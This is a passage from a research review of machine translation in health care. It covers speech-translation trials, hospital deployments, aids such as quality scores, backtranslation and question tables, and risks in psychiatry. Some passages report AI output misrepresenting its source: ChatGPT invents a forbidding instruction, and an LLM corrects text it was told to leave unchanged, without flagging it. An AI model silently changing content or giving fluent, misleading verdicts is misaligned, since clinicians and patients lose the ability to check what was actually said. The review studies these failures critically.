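UD Talk translated from speech and Google Translate from a perfect transcript, yet their Japanese was identical for 87% of the utterances. Speech recognition therefore seems to add few errors when one person reads clearly, though it would probably add more in a real clinic, with several voices and background noise. Because Google Translate's transcript was perfect, its low scores came from translating ordinary conversation badly.

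One relative stumbled over the Chinese for "kidney index", a measure of kidney function, and started the phrase again. Google Translate and UD Talk both produced a sentence about the patient's finger and the "index finger" of his kidney. ChatGPT correctly wrote that his kidney function values were very bad. The relative also said that he really couldn't have any more injections, but ChatGPT translated this into Japanese as someone having told the relative that he must not have any more. A Japanese-speaking doctor might wrongly conclude that a colleague had forbidden the injections.

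Chao and colleagues cite this exchange in ChatGPT's favor, and its version is clearly more useful than the others. But the instruction it invented is harder to notice as an error, because it sounds like something a family would say. A doctor who heard about a kidney's index finger would ask what the relative meant. The interpreters praised ChatGPT for clarifying implied meanings and restructuring broken sentences, but doing so may also have produced the invented instruction.

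### How the voice affects clinicians' confidence

Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, tested a complete speech system that their own university in Houston had developed. Native speakers performed three scripted ear, nose and throat visits in English and Spanish, so actors' mistakes and background noise had little effect. LingualAI transcribed each line, refined the text for clinical use, translated it and spoke the result. The refining step might correct a transcription error such as "liberty disease", but it could also replace an unusual symptom with a more familiar one.

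Nine bilingual clinicians rated LingualAI and certified interpreters on 5-point scales without being told which was which. LingualAI trailed by 0.07 points on terminology and 0.13 on meaning, passing a noninferiority test with a margin of 0.30 on both. It failed on clarity, where it trailed by 0.50, and on fluency, where it trailed by 1.13. With a margin of 0.20, the one used in Seattle for written instructions, it passed only on terminology.

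Clinicians' confidence in using the translations was 0.61 points lower for LingualAI, a much larger gap than the one for meaning. They complained of monotone speech and misplaced pauses, so the voice may have reduced their confidence more than the content did. If so, a more natural voice would make clinicians trust the app more without making its translations more accurate. Clinicians could also have recognized the synthetic voice as a machine's, and those who distrust machines might then have given it lower scores. The raters often disagreed with one another, and scripted lines are easier to translate than an anxious patient's account of a symptom.

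### Live consultations in Geneva and Sydney

The Geneva study, published in February 2024, is largely outdated as a measure of the software, but it remains one of the few studies of speech translation in real appointments. Fourteen doctors, nurses and other staff at the university hospital's primary care division used Microsoft Translator in 52 consultations, in 13 languages. They achieved their goals in 43 consultations (83%) but were satisfied with the communication in only 28 (54%).

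Staff thought that both sides had understood each other in 34 consultations. In at least nine others, they considered their goals achieved but did not think understanding had been mutual. Some goals, such as taking a blood pressure reading, need little conversation, but a report that an app "worked" may mean only that the clinician finished the task.

The language made a large difference. Staff achieved their goals in 32 of 34 consultations in European languages and 11 of 18 in other languages. They were satisfied with communication in 24 of the European-language consultations and 4 of the others.

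Hudelson and Chappuis did not systematically check the translations, so nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Only 11 patients answered a question about their satisfaction with the consultation. Staff often forgot to ask patients the study's questions or did not have time, and they may have been especially likely to skip them after a difficult conversation.

The Sydney study, conducted in June and July 2025, did check accuracy. Ten women with low-risk pregnancies had one appointment with an interpreter and a later one through the app, with an interpreter listening. Half were satisfied with the app, and six said it was no harder to understand than an interpreter. The interpreters who listened and later reviewed the transcripts found factual errors in six of the ten consultations. They considered four misleading enough to cause harm. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the app an average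 of 3.2 for preserving meaning.

Six of the ten women reported no difficulty, but six of the ten consultations contained factual errors, so at least two women reported no difficulty with a translation that was partly wrong. Seven women said they would still prefer a human interpreter in future, so satisfaction with one appointment did not mean they preferred the app.

Chow and colleagues warn that the interpreters knew they were assessing a machine that might threaten their jobs. One interpreter also assessed nine of the ten consultations. A strict assessor could easily score clarity 3 where another would score it 5, but factual errors are less a matter of opinion. Ten consultations are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why patients' satisfaction cannot replace a check of the translation.

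### What conversation can repair

In Geneva, listeners often frowned or laughed at a strange translation, and the speaker then repeated or rephrased the sentence. Clinicians also wrote down medicine names and numbers so they didn't need the app for the words most likely to matter. Sometimes people ignored a bad translation because they had understood the main point.

An on-screen transcript makes some errors easier to catch. In the pediatric emergency test, the clinician and patient each checked the app's transcript of what they had said in their own language. This exposed every misinterpretation that began with a misheard word or misunderstood syntax in that language. Users cannot tell from this check whether the app translated a correct transcript correctly. The women in Sydney could not check for errors this way because they could hear the app's voice but not see the transcripts.

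The value of repair depends on the share of errors that people notice. Let n be the number of utterances in a consultation, p the probability of a serious error in each one, and r the share of errors that the speakers notice and correct. With repair included, the earlier formula for errors in whole documents becomes:

P(at least one uncorrected error) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

If a consultation has 120 utterances, about the average in Taiwan, and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, the probability of at least one serious error is 70%. The probability that at least one remains uncorrected falls to 45% if people correct half of the errors, and to 11% if they correct nine in ten.

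Better software could lower both the error rate, p, and the share of errors that people notice, r. If a new model made half as many errors but translated so naturally that people noticed only half of them instead of nine in ten, the probability of an uncorrected error would rise from 11% to 26%. These numbers are invented, and a model that made far fewer errors would be safer even if people noticed none of them. The studies above do not measure r, so they cannot show how much conversation protects against errors.

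Patients and clinicians are least likely to catch a mistranslation when it makes sense, as when a patient answers "yes" to a mistranslated question about allergies. They mostly notice and correct the strange errors, so the errors that remain are disproportionately medically plausible ones.

Correcting misunderstandings also takes time. The wearable devices in the rhinology study shortened visits by 14% to 32% compared with a human interpreter. If a clinic used all the time saved to see more patients, clinicians would have less chance to rephrase and check. Rushed speakers in Geneva hesitated more, which caused further speech recognition errors.

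### Deployments in Melbourne and Northern Ireland

Hospitals have begun to use speech translation before larger studies have been done. In Melbourne, Monash Health is testing a tool from the Australian company Heidi during consultations and inpatient care. Lagonsin (2026) reported in June, in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, that the tool would initially cover 10 commonly spoken languages. Interpreters will continue to handle complex or sensitive conversations.

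Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* announces the trial's aims, including better safety and fewer misunderstandings, but gives no results. The hospital network has 70 in-house interpreters covering 29 languages and dialects, according to Monash Health's *Interpreter services*, while people in its area speak more than 130 languages. A tool that starts with common languages may therefore shorten waits for patients the interpreters can already serve, but do little at first for those with no interpreter.

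Northern Ireland has a longer record of use. In August 2024, Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* announced a pilot of handheld translators in the Craigavon and Daisy Hill emergency departments and in general practices. Staff were to use them when a patient arrived without an interpreter or when none was available for an urgent appointment. BBC News' *Translation tech tackles health language barriers* quotes a Craigavon clerk who used one to learn that a Polish patient was worried about chest pain. The clerk does not speak Polish, but staff can check such a message by having the patient point to the pain and by running a heart test.

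*Trial a Translator* (2025), the pilot's own report card from the region's Children and Young People's Strategic Partnership (CYPSP), reports survey results. All respondents found the device, a Vasco V4, easy to use, about 95% thought it improved contact with patients, and 67% had no difficulties with it. The report card does not give the number of respondents or any measure of accuracy. It warns that the device can fail where the signal is poor and that some languages appear only as text, which excludes patients who cannot read.

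Several patients quoted in the report card valued the privacy of talking without a third person present, as did patients in the interview studies. The report card advises users to speak clearly and check the words on the screen, but a clinician who reads only English cannot check the text in the patient's language, which was also a limitation in the pediatric test.

Digital Health's *Southampton GPs trial handheld translation device for patients* (2024) reports that Pocketalk, a handheld translator, was established in 10 hospitals in Ireland, and that a program director at the public body funding a trial in English general practices called the trial's results positive. In Geneva, an earlier Pocketalk model failed in all four consultations in which staff tried it, because of poor speech recognition and probably an unstable connection. A newer model may well be better, but the number of hospitals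 using Pocketalk does not show how accurately it translates.

Newton Emerson's December 2026 *Irish Times* column *Lost in translation* presented AI translation in health care as a good news story and argued that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Speech is hard to recognize in an emergency department, but waiting for an interpreter is also most dangerous there, so success in that setting would not justify using the same device to obtain consent for planned surgery.

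## Experiments on quality scores, backtranslation and explanations

Researchers have developed several aids for people who must decide whether to hand over a translation they cannot read. One is a quality score computed by a separate program. Another is backtranslation, which translates the output back into the author's language. Newer aids highlight doubtful words, describe errors in a few sentences, or compare answers to questions about the text. The useful experiments test whether these aids help people rely on translations appropriately, not just trust them more.

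### How quality estimation works

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with. Developers take a multilingual model and train it further on source sentences and their machine translations, along with either people's ratings of those translations or a measure of how much editing they needed. The model can then score a new translation by predicting its rating or how much editing it needs.

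The people who supplied the training ratings were judging general quality, not danger to a patient. A twenty-word translation may therefore deserve a good rating even if its one wrong word is a dose.

The number also means little to a doctor. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used a program called COMET-QE, whose scores run from −1 to 1, and converted each score into one of three statements:

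- above 0.101: the meaning is consistent with the source;
- from 0.072 to 0.101: the translation retains most of the meaning;
- below 0.072: the translation preserves only some of the meaning and misses significant parts.

They set these thresholds using one bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences from simulated consultations, which mostly concerned respiratory illness. Only 0.03 points separate the best statement from the worst on a scale that spans two points, so a small error in the score can cause a reassuring statement to appear instead of a warning.

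### How backtranslation works

To produce a backtranslation, the software translates an English sentence into another language, such as Chinese, and then translates the Chinese into English without using the original. The writer of the sentence then compares the two English versions. Many people already do this by pressing the button that swaps the languages in a translation app.

A difference between the original and the backtranslation can come from either translation step. In the physician experiment, "You were in the hospital" came back as "You are in the hospital". Chinese verbs do not change form to show tense, so the software may have chosen the wrong tense when translating back into English. A doctor who saw the change might reject a Chinese sentence that patients would have understood.

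Backtranslation can also hide an error. Suppose a nurse writes "call us if you notice any discharge", meaning fluid from a wound, and the software translates "discharge" as *alta*, the Spanish word for release from hospital. The instruction makes no sense to the patient, but *alta* translates back into English as "discharge", so the nurse sees the original sentence and concludes that the translation is correct.

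Backtranslation may also have hidden an error in a psychiatric term. Xie, Ji and colleagues (2021) report in *Detecting Symptom Errors in Neural Machine Translation of Patient Health Information* that Google Translate consistently translated "depression" into Chinese as "frustration". The backtranslations they print still say "depression", so a doctor who compared only the English versions would not have found the mistake.

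Using a different model for the backtranslation is of limited help. Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,550 pairs of backtranslations in their study of four recent LLMs. The average similarity to the original English was 0.949 when a different model did the backtranslation and 0.950 when the same model did both steps. This suggests that the high scores were not mainly due to models recognizing their own phrasing, although Claude's score fell from 0.987 to 0.976. A second model would also translate *alta* as "discharge", because that is a correct translation.

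Anyaegbuna and colleagues also compared the four models' translations with each other and found an average similarity of 0.946. They argue that a model with systematic errors would have stood out. But it would not have if the other models had made the same errors, which is plausible when the English text is ambiguous.

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which people wrote in a language they did not know. Seeing a backtranslation made them more confident in the text they produced but did not improve the text. The task was booking a hotel room, where a mistake does much less harm than one in a discharge instruction.

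### Explaining the model or warning about the translation

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) distinguishes between mechanistic and functional explanations. Mechanistic explanations describe a model's inner workings, such as which English words most influenced its choice of a Chinese word. Functional explanations show the user where a translation may be wrong and what the reader might misunderstand.

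One sentence in the physician experiment recommended a week-long "clonazepam bridge", meaning a short course of the drug to cover the patient until another treatment takes effect. Google's Chinese translation read roughly as "Clonazepam-am-bridge". The doctor would learn more from a warning that the patient may not understand why they are taking the drug than from a mechanistic explanation, which might trace the odd ending to the English word "bridge".

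Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations meant to prevent over-reliance can increase blind trust in incorrect predictions. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) cites further research in which explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. A likely reason is that an explanation gives people grounds for agreeing with the software. Someone who cannot check a translation may also be unable to check an explanation of it.

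The experiments below all test warnings about translations. None shows users how the translation model works internally, so they provide no evidence that this kind of transparency would improve clinicians' decisions.

### The experiment with 65 physicians

Mehandru and colleagues took 28 sentences from six real emergency discharge instructions written at the University of California, San Francisco, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. They favored complex sentences and words with several meanings. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and how much clinical risk it posed. They found 15 adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated nine as posing a moderate, high or life-threatening risk.

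The 65 participants were physicians who knew no Chinese. Each first saw all 28 sentences with their translations and no aid. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. They then went through the same sentences again with a randomly assigned aid. 30 physicians saw a statement from the quality estimation software, and 35 saw a backtranslation by Google Translate.

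The main outcome was confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards people for being sure when they are right and penalizes them for being sure when they are wrong. A decision was right if the physician gave the patient an adequate translation or withheld an inadequate one. For S sentences, the measure is:

CWA = (100 ÷ S) × Σ (dᵢ × cᵢ ÷ 5)

Here dᵢ is +1 if the decision about sentence i was right and −1 if it was wrong, and cᵢ is the confidence rating. The scale runs from −100, for someone who is always wrong and completely sure, to 100, for someone who is always right and completely sure.

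Suppose a physician makes 18 right decisions at confidence 4 and 10 wrong ones at confidence 3. The right decisions add 18 × 0.8 = 14.4 and the wrong ones subtract 10 × 0.6 = 6. Dividing the remaining 8.4 by 28 and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 30. If the physician had made the wrong decisions at confidence 5, those decisions would have subtracted 10, and the score would have been 16. The share of right decisions is 64% in both cases.

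The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation (p = 0.03), but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation (p = 0.7). Quality estimation is a more likely cause of the larger improvement than practice. Physicians always worked without an aid first, which gave both groups the same practice, but only the quality estimation group improved significantly.

The improvement was modest. If the physicians had rated their confidence as 3 every time, a rise from 11.2 to 19.6 would mean about two more correct decisions out of 28.

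### Which dangerous translations physicians caught

Confidence-weighted accuracy does not account for how dangerous a mistake is, so a physician who withholds a harmless translation loses as many points as an equally confident physician who hands over a life-threatening one. The results look very different for the dangerous translations alone. The table gives the share of physicians who made the right decision on the six of the nine riskier translations that the paper prints as examples.

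| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With backtranslation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Draining of a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| A pain medicine that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

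On average, 87% of the backtranslation group made the right decision about these sentences, compared with 46% of the quality estimation group. The researchers chose the examples, so the gap may be smaller for all nine. However, they also found in a statistical comparison that backtranslation exposed more of the high-risk errors.

The scoring software was partly at fault. It rated two of the nine risky translations as fully consistent with the source, five as retaining most of the meaning, and only two as missing significant parts. The middle five included both high-risk translations. About half of the physicians would have handed over the one on antibiotics, and nearly two-thirds the one on the knee. Physicians probably found "most of the meaning" acceptable, but the part missing from an antibiotic instruction may be how often to take the drug.

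A stricter rule would have made the same software safer. If a hospital had handed over only translations with the top rating, it would have withheld seven of the nine risky translations among these 28 sentences, but also five of the 15 adequate ones. It would have made 19 right decisions, which at a constant confidence of 3 gives a score of 21, slightly above the 19.6 that the physicians achieved using their own judgment. With only 28 sentences, these figures could easily change in another sample, but they suggest that the wording of a warning can matter as much as the score it is based on.

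Physicians who used backtranslation did better on inadequate translations but worse on adequate ones, so their overall score stayed about the same. They had become more suspicious in general, probably because a clumsy translation back into English can make good Chinese look bad. False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where a larger share of translations is likely to be adequate. Almost half of the translations in the experiment were inadequate, while Khoong and colleagues had found 19% of Google's Chinese sentences inaccurate in a full set of discharge instructions.

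The instructions to participants may also have encouraged caution. The researchers told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the discharge instructions with the patient, so withholding the written version would do little harm. A doctor with no interpreter might accept more translations, including more bad ones. The researchers also asked participants to ignore lawsuits and regulations, which strongly influence clinicians in practice.

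### Why confidence in an aid is a poor measure of safety

After the task, physicians rated their confidence in using the system in their clinical work. The average was 2.6 out of 5 in the quality estimation group and 1.6 in the backtranslation group. Quality estimation caught fewer dangerous errors, so a hospital that chose between the two by surveying its staff would have picked the less safe aid.

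The low rating for backtranslation may be a sign that it worked. Google Translate produced both the translations and the backtranslations, so physicians who had just read awkward English such as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection" had good reason to lose confidence in it. The quality statements were calmly worded and didn't show the text of the errors, so physicians had less to alarm them.

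Neither aid was clearly better overall. Quality estimation helped physicians release more of the good translations, and backtranslation helped them stop more of the bad ones. Which benefit matters more depends on how much harm an error could do. Several false alarms are worth accepting to catch a wrong antibiotic dose, but not to catch a mistake in directions to the parking garage.

Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality scores with backtranslation, but did not test this. A physician might use the backtranslation to check a sentence with a low score, or might trust a high score despite an odd backtranslation. When the researchers asked physicians how they would like translation quality reported, the physicians most wanted a simple indication of whether a translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant error categories. The simple indication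 would be the easiest to use, but it would also reveal the least about errors when the software gives a risky translation its top rating.

The experiment covered one language and a 2023 version of Google Translate. The physicians were volunteers recruited because they were easy to reach. No patients read the translations, so the experiment relied on bilingual physicians' predictions of harm instead of observing what patients did.

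### Predicting risk from the English text

Another way to help clinicians is to warn them before they translate anything. Two studies from 2021 trained programs to predict from an English article whether Google Translate would make a serious error translating it. Xie and colleagues covered articles about depression translated into Chinese, and *Supporting Risk-Aware Use of Online Translation Tools in Delivering Mental Healthcare Services* (Xie, Ji and colleagues, 2021) covered articles about anxiety translated into Spanish.

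The researchers collected patient information from health organizations' websites, translated each article and labeled it risky or safe. They then described the English text with measurable features, including the number of long words, how widely each word occurs in everyday British English, and the subjects the words belonged to, such as health or happiness. The Spanish study added measures of emotional tone. An automatic procedure selected the most useful of 159 candidate features for depression and 251 for anxiety, with some adjustment by the researchers for depression. A relevance vector machine, a type of statistical classifier, then used the selected features to estimate the probability that an article was risky.

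| | Depression, into Chinese | Anxiety, into Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 337 | 557 |
| Articles labeled risky | 170 (50%) | 270 (48%) |
| Features in the final classifier | 12 | 33 |
| Risky test articles it flagged | 45 of 53 (85%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Safe test articles it cleared | 40 of 49 (82%) | 63 of 85 (74%) |
| Area under the curve | 0.887 | 0.718 |

The area under the curve is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen risky article a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

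The Spanish classifier is too weak to justify reassurance. Nearly a third of the test articles it cleared (29 of 92) were risky. Xie and colleagues nevertheless write that health professionals "can feel reassured" about translating an article with a risk estimate below 50%.

The depression classifier did better, but 0.887 is probably optimistic. The researchers compared 52 versions on the same test articles and reported the best one, which favors a version that happened to suit those articles. That version averaged 0.773 in earlier checks within the training data.

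The meaning of a warning also depends on how often the translation software makes errors. The researchers calculate it with Bayes' rule:

odds of an error after a warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of risky articles that the classifier flags divided by the share of safe articles that it flags, which for depression is 0.849 ÷ 0.184 = 4.6. In the test set, 52% of the articles were risky, or odds of about 1.08 to 1. A warning raised the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If better translation software made serious errors in only 10% of articles, and the classifier worked just as well, a warning would mean a probability of only 34%, so about two out of three warnings would be false alarms.

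The classifiers do not take the translation as input, so their estimates would stay the same if Google improved its software. Updating the estimates would require labeling new translations and retraining the classifiers.

Bilingual researchers produced the labels by comparing the English articles with backtranslations. They agreed closely with one another, but the method could miss errors that disappear when the text is translated back into English. It can also make a harmless paraphrase look like an error. Xie and colleagues' examples of errors include "high blood pressure", which returned as "hypertension", and "psychomotor", which returned as "mental movement", though only the second change would be likely to confuse a patient.

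### How far the mental-health classifiers are interpretable

Xie and colleagues describe their classifiers as interpretable because each gives a probability, uses a limited number of features and relies on properties of English that anyone can measure. This is an advantage over a program that outputs only yes or no. Surprisingly, familiar words were more likely to be associated with errors than specialized medical terms were. This is plausible because "restless" has more possible translations than the name of a drug.

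But the features do not show a clinician where the error is. An article may receive a high estimate because it contains many function words, such as "of" and "with", while the mistake is in the translation of "guilt". The estimate covers the whole article, but a nurse would need to know which sentence to fix.

In the Spanish study, several features may just measure article length. Risky articles averaged 811 one-syllable words, compared with 560 in safe ones, and had about one and a half times as many function words and long words. A longer article, like a longer discharge sheet, has more chances to contain at least one error. If the classifier learned to detect length, using it to revise a text would mostly mean making the text shorter.

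The researchers propose that health workers edit the English text and rerun the classifier until its risk estimate is low enough. They did not report translating edited articles to check whether the errors were gone. A feature that correlates with errors may not cause them, so an editor could lower the estimate by shortening sentences without changing the word that gets mistranslated.

Neither study tested the classifiers on clinicians or patients, so neither provides evidence that the classifiers increased anyone's trust or helped anyone rely on the right translations. An interpretable model might do both, but showing that would take an experiment like the one with 65 physicians.

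### Question tables, highlights and explanations from an LLM

A 2025 method called AskQE is meant to make backtranslation easier to use. Software extracts facts from the English source and writes questions about them. An LLM then answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation. If the source says "take one tablet every other day" and the translation omits "other", the question "How often should the patient take a tablet?" would get the answers "every other day" and "every day". The user sees the two answers side by side, which is easier than finding one changed word in a paragraph. Ki and colleagues compare the method to teach-back, though software answers the questions instead of the patient.

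Ki and colleagues tested how well this feedback helped people in *Should I Share this Translation?* They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor or needed a bilingual person's review. Half were safe. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four aids:

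- colored highlights on the Spanish words that a quality estimation program considered wrong;
- a short assessment of the translation by an LLM, Llama 3;
- a backtranslation by Google Translate;
- a table of AskQE questions and answers.

The results below come from the second decision. The third column shows how often people abandoned a right decision after seeing the aid, and the fourth shows how often they kept a wrong one.

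| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Confidence-weighted accuracy | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 65% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 24 | 3.89 |
| LLM explanation | 69% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 35 | 4.11 |
| Backtranslation | 72% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 39 | 4.06 |
| Question table | 77% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 49 | 4.22 |

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The highlights probably failed because they marked words in Spanish, which the participants could not read. Participants could see which words might be mistranslated, but not whether the error was minor, such as a misplaced comma, or serious, such as a wrong dose.

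The question table had the best final results, but it was not significantly better than backtranslation, and its users had also done somewhat better before they saw any aid. Accuracy rose from each group's first decisions by 18.7% with backtranslation and 16.1% with the question table. Both aids let people compare two English texts and draw their own conclusions, which may matter more than the exact format.

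LLM explanations led people to change right decisions to wrong ones most often, in 13.3% of decisions, almost twice the rate for backtranslation. Yet people found the two aids equally helpful and reported almost equal trust in them. With about 18 people per group, small differences in these ratings mean little, but the ratings did not show that LLM explanations misled people more often. This fits the older evidence on blind trust, since people easily accept a fluent verdict and have trouble checking it.

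Ki and colleagues call these changes over-reliance, by which they mean too much reliance on the aid, not on the translation. Many of the changes seem to have involved people who rightly thought a translation was safe and then asked for an unnecessary review. That wastes a translator's time and delays the patient, but it is less dangerous than handing over a bad translation.

Participants using highlights, backtranslation or the question table were also better at recognizing good translations than at catching bad ones. Even with the question table, they made the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time.

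Backtranslation did much better in this experiment than in the one with physicians, where confidence-weighted accuracy was only 8.6. The materials may explain the difference. The researchers chose examples on which bilingual judges agreed strongly, and an LLM had inserted the errors into human translations, so Google Translate was backtranslating mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, the same system often makes the mistake and translates it back, which makes the error more likely to disappear in the backtranslation.

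### From artificial errors to real ones

AskQE detects deliberately introduced errors more easily than naturally occurring ones. When Ki and colleagues tested it on translations they had altered, the average score for how well answers matched was 0.82 out of 1 after a spelling mistake and 0.50 after a change of meaning. On unaltered biomedical translations, the average was 0.74 for those with no error and 0.69 for those with a critical error, so a user would have trouble using the score to tell them apart.

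The method also had difficulty with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". It can miss any error its questions don't cover, and it usually generated only three or four per passage. It also shares a weakness with backtranslation. If a Spanish sentence contains *alta* and the backtranslation says "discharge", both answers will say "discharge" too. Ki and colleagues argue that backtranslating with a good system is unlikely to conceal errors and will more often cause false alarms. This is probably right for most errors, but less so for words with several meanings, which are common in medicine.

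They also simulated decisions on the biomedical translations by accepting or rejecting each one according to its score. Decisions based on AskQE matched professional judgments 76% of the time, versus 69% for a score that directly compares the source with its backtranslation and 64% for the best quality estimation program. No people took part in the simulation, so it doesn't show how a clinician would interpret the table.

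A hospital could also use software to select translations for a professional to check, without asking the clinician to interpret a score. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, tested this idea on 310 German radiology reports that DeepL had translated into English. Eight radiologists made 520 assessments, rating the translations and correcting errors. The researchers then tested whether automatic scores and LLM judges could identify the reports that needed review. They conclude in their title that machine-translated reports "still need expert review".

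### Readers who cannot see the original meaning

Most of these aids are for the person who wrote the text. A backtranslation into English would not help a patient, who can read only the translation. *Should I Share this Translation?* notes that, for patients, explanations would need to be in their own language and questions would need to be drawn from the translated text.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put English speakers in roughly the patient's position. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors read four Spanish messages with English translations, and the second and third translations contained errors. For each message, they rated the translation, chose which of two pictures it described and said how confident they were. In one message, the speaker said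 in Spanish that they had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The English translation had "write letters and signs" instead, which pointed to a wall of handwritten notes rather than the decorated floor.

Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when an error changed the meaning in this way, but they were no less confident than when the translation was correct. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice awkward English, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one, although other English speakers had spotted such errors when the researchers tested the materials. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations more because they could not judge them and did not know what else to do than because they believed them.

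Patients may use translation apps without particularly trusting them. A parent who follows a machine-translated medicine label may have nothing else to go on, like the Pashto speaker who called Google Translate the only option. An aid that lowers such a person's trust without offering another source of help would worry them without making them safer.

The researchers also told visitors after each choice whether it was right. Willingness to use the translator again was slightly lower among people misled by errors (2.90 out of 5) than among those who had seen harmless errors (3.00). It was lowest among those who had seen awkward but harmless English (2.81). The differences are small, but they suggest that clumsy wording can damage trust at least as much as a dangerous mistake.

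The museum task was brief and low-stakes. People who volunteer for a language experiment may also check translations more carefully than most patients do, in which case patients would miss even more errors.

Highlights might work better for patients than they did for English speakers looking at Spanish, because patients can read the highlighted words. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a design that can test this. Participants hear French and read an English translation, with either highlighted errors, a French transcript or no aid. They select the sentences that need professional retranslation so that a computer can answer questions about the passage correctly. A correct answer earns up to 12 points, but sending one of the four sentences for retranslation reduces this to nine, and sending all four reduces it to zero.

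The penalty makes the task more like working in a hospital, where translators cannot check everything and a user who distrusts every sentence is not much help. But the highlights come from comparing the translation with a correct English version. A clinic would not have one, so its highlights would probably be less accurate than those in the experiment.

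## Evidence from psychiatry and other high-stakes conversations

Quality scores, backtranslations and question tables help people judge whether a translation keeps the content of a text, but psychiatrists need more than the content. A cardiologist can compare a patient's account with an electrocardiogram, but no blood test or scan confirms most psychiatric diagnoses, so psychiatrists rely on what patients say, how they say it and how they behave. A translation good enough for arranging a prescription refill could therefore leave out some of the evidence for a diagnosis.

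### What psychiatrists learn from speech

When a psychiatrist asks how a patient's mood has been, the speed and tone of the answer matter as well as the words. Long pauses and a flat voice can be signs of depression, and very fast speech that is hard to interrupt can be a sign of mania. Some people with schizophrenia drift between unconnected ideas, invent words or lose track of what they were saying halfway through a sentence. Psychiatrists call this thought disorder, and they can recognize it even when the patient is talking about something as ordinary as the weather.

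Patients also describe distress indirectly. English speakers talk of "a weight on my shoulders" or "a pain in the neck", two examples from *Impact of the increased asylum seeker population*, an evaluation of a UK mental health crisis service. Translated word for word, either could sound like a complaint about the spine. Korean speakers may report *hwabyung*, which *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes as intense anger about an injustice that social constraints prevent a person from expressing. It often comes with a tight chest or a feeling of rising heat. Translating it only as "anger" leaves out the physical symptoms, while translating only the physical symptoms may lead to heart tests.

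Hints about death can be just as indirect. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (Schoene, Ortega and colleagues, 2024) gives the Danish example of "putting down the wooden clogs," which means dying. A clinician who read a literal English translation would probably not realize the patient was talking about death.

A written transcript preserves much of the information a psychiatrist needs. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten LLMs read transcripts of three simulated interviews and rated 100 items, such as symptoms and behavior. The best two had an accuracy of 72% against an expert panel's ratings, higher than most of the 108 early-career clinicians who watched the full recordings. But the models marked more items as "not assessable", especially those that depend on observing the patient. The study did not test translation,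 so its results only show how much information remains after transcription.

### How translation could hide or create a symptom

Translation software learns mostly from coherent text, so it may make incoherent speech sound coherent. Suppose a patient says in Vietnamese, "I went to the market because the market knows, and knows is a river." The software might translate this as "I went to the market because I know it is by the river." Anyone rating fluency would prefer that version, even though it removes the sign of thought disorder. The software may also replace a word the patient invented with a real one that looks or sounds similar.

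Speech apps could hide other signs. Speech recognition may drop hesitations and repetitions, and the app's delay makes it harder to judge how long the patient took to answer. A psychiatrist in the same room still hears the patient's voice, but cannot match a change of tone to particular words.

Software can also make a healthy patient appear ill. In the pediatric emergency test, speech recognition turned "little one" into "Italy won". A psychiatrist who read several such phrases in a row might suspect disordered thinking. The psychiatrist cannot tell whether disjointed English comes from the patient or the software. The software may also have tidied a patient's disjointed speech into orderly English.

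No study seems to have translated the speech of people with thought disorder and asked psychiatrists whether they could still recognize the disorder. There is, however, indirect evidence that LLMs tidy what they translate. Interpreters in Taiwan praised ChatGPT for restructuring broken sentences. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) used an open model, Gemma 4, to translate 1,048 Romanian psychiatric cases, with instructions not to add or remove information. The model still corrected incomplete test names, for example changing "MDRS" to "MADRS", a depression scale. Those corrections were helpful, but a model that fixes a doctor's slip without flagging it might also fix a patient's disordered sentence.

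### Figurative language in recorded telepsychiatry interviews

*The Use of Automated Machine Translation to Translate Figurative Language* (Tougas, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared machine translation with human interpreters on metaphors, idioms, euphemisms and similar expressions. It covered six Spanish-speaking patients with psychiatric disorders, randomly selected from a trial with 114 participants. The trial had excluded people with suicidal thoughts or plans, so the study cannot show how either method translates what such patients say.

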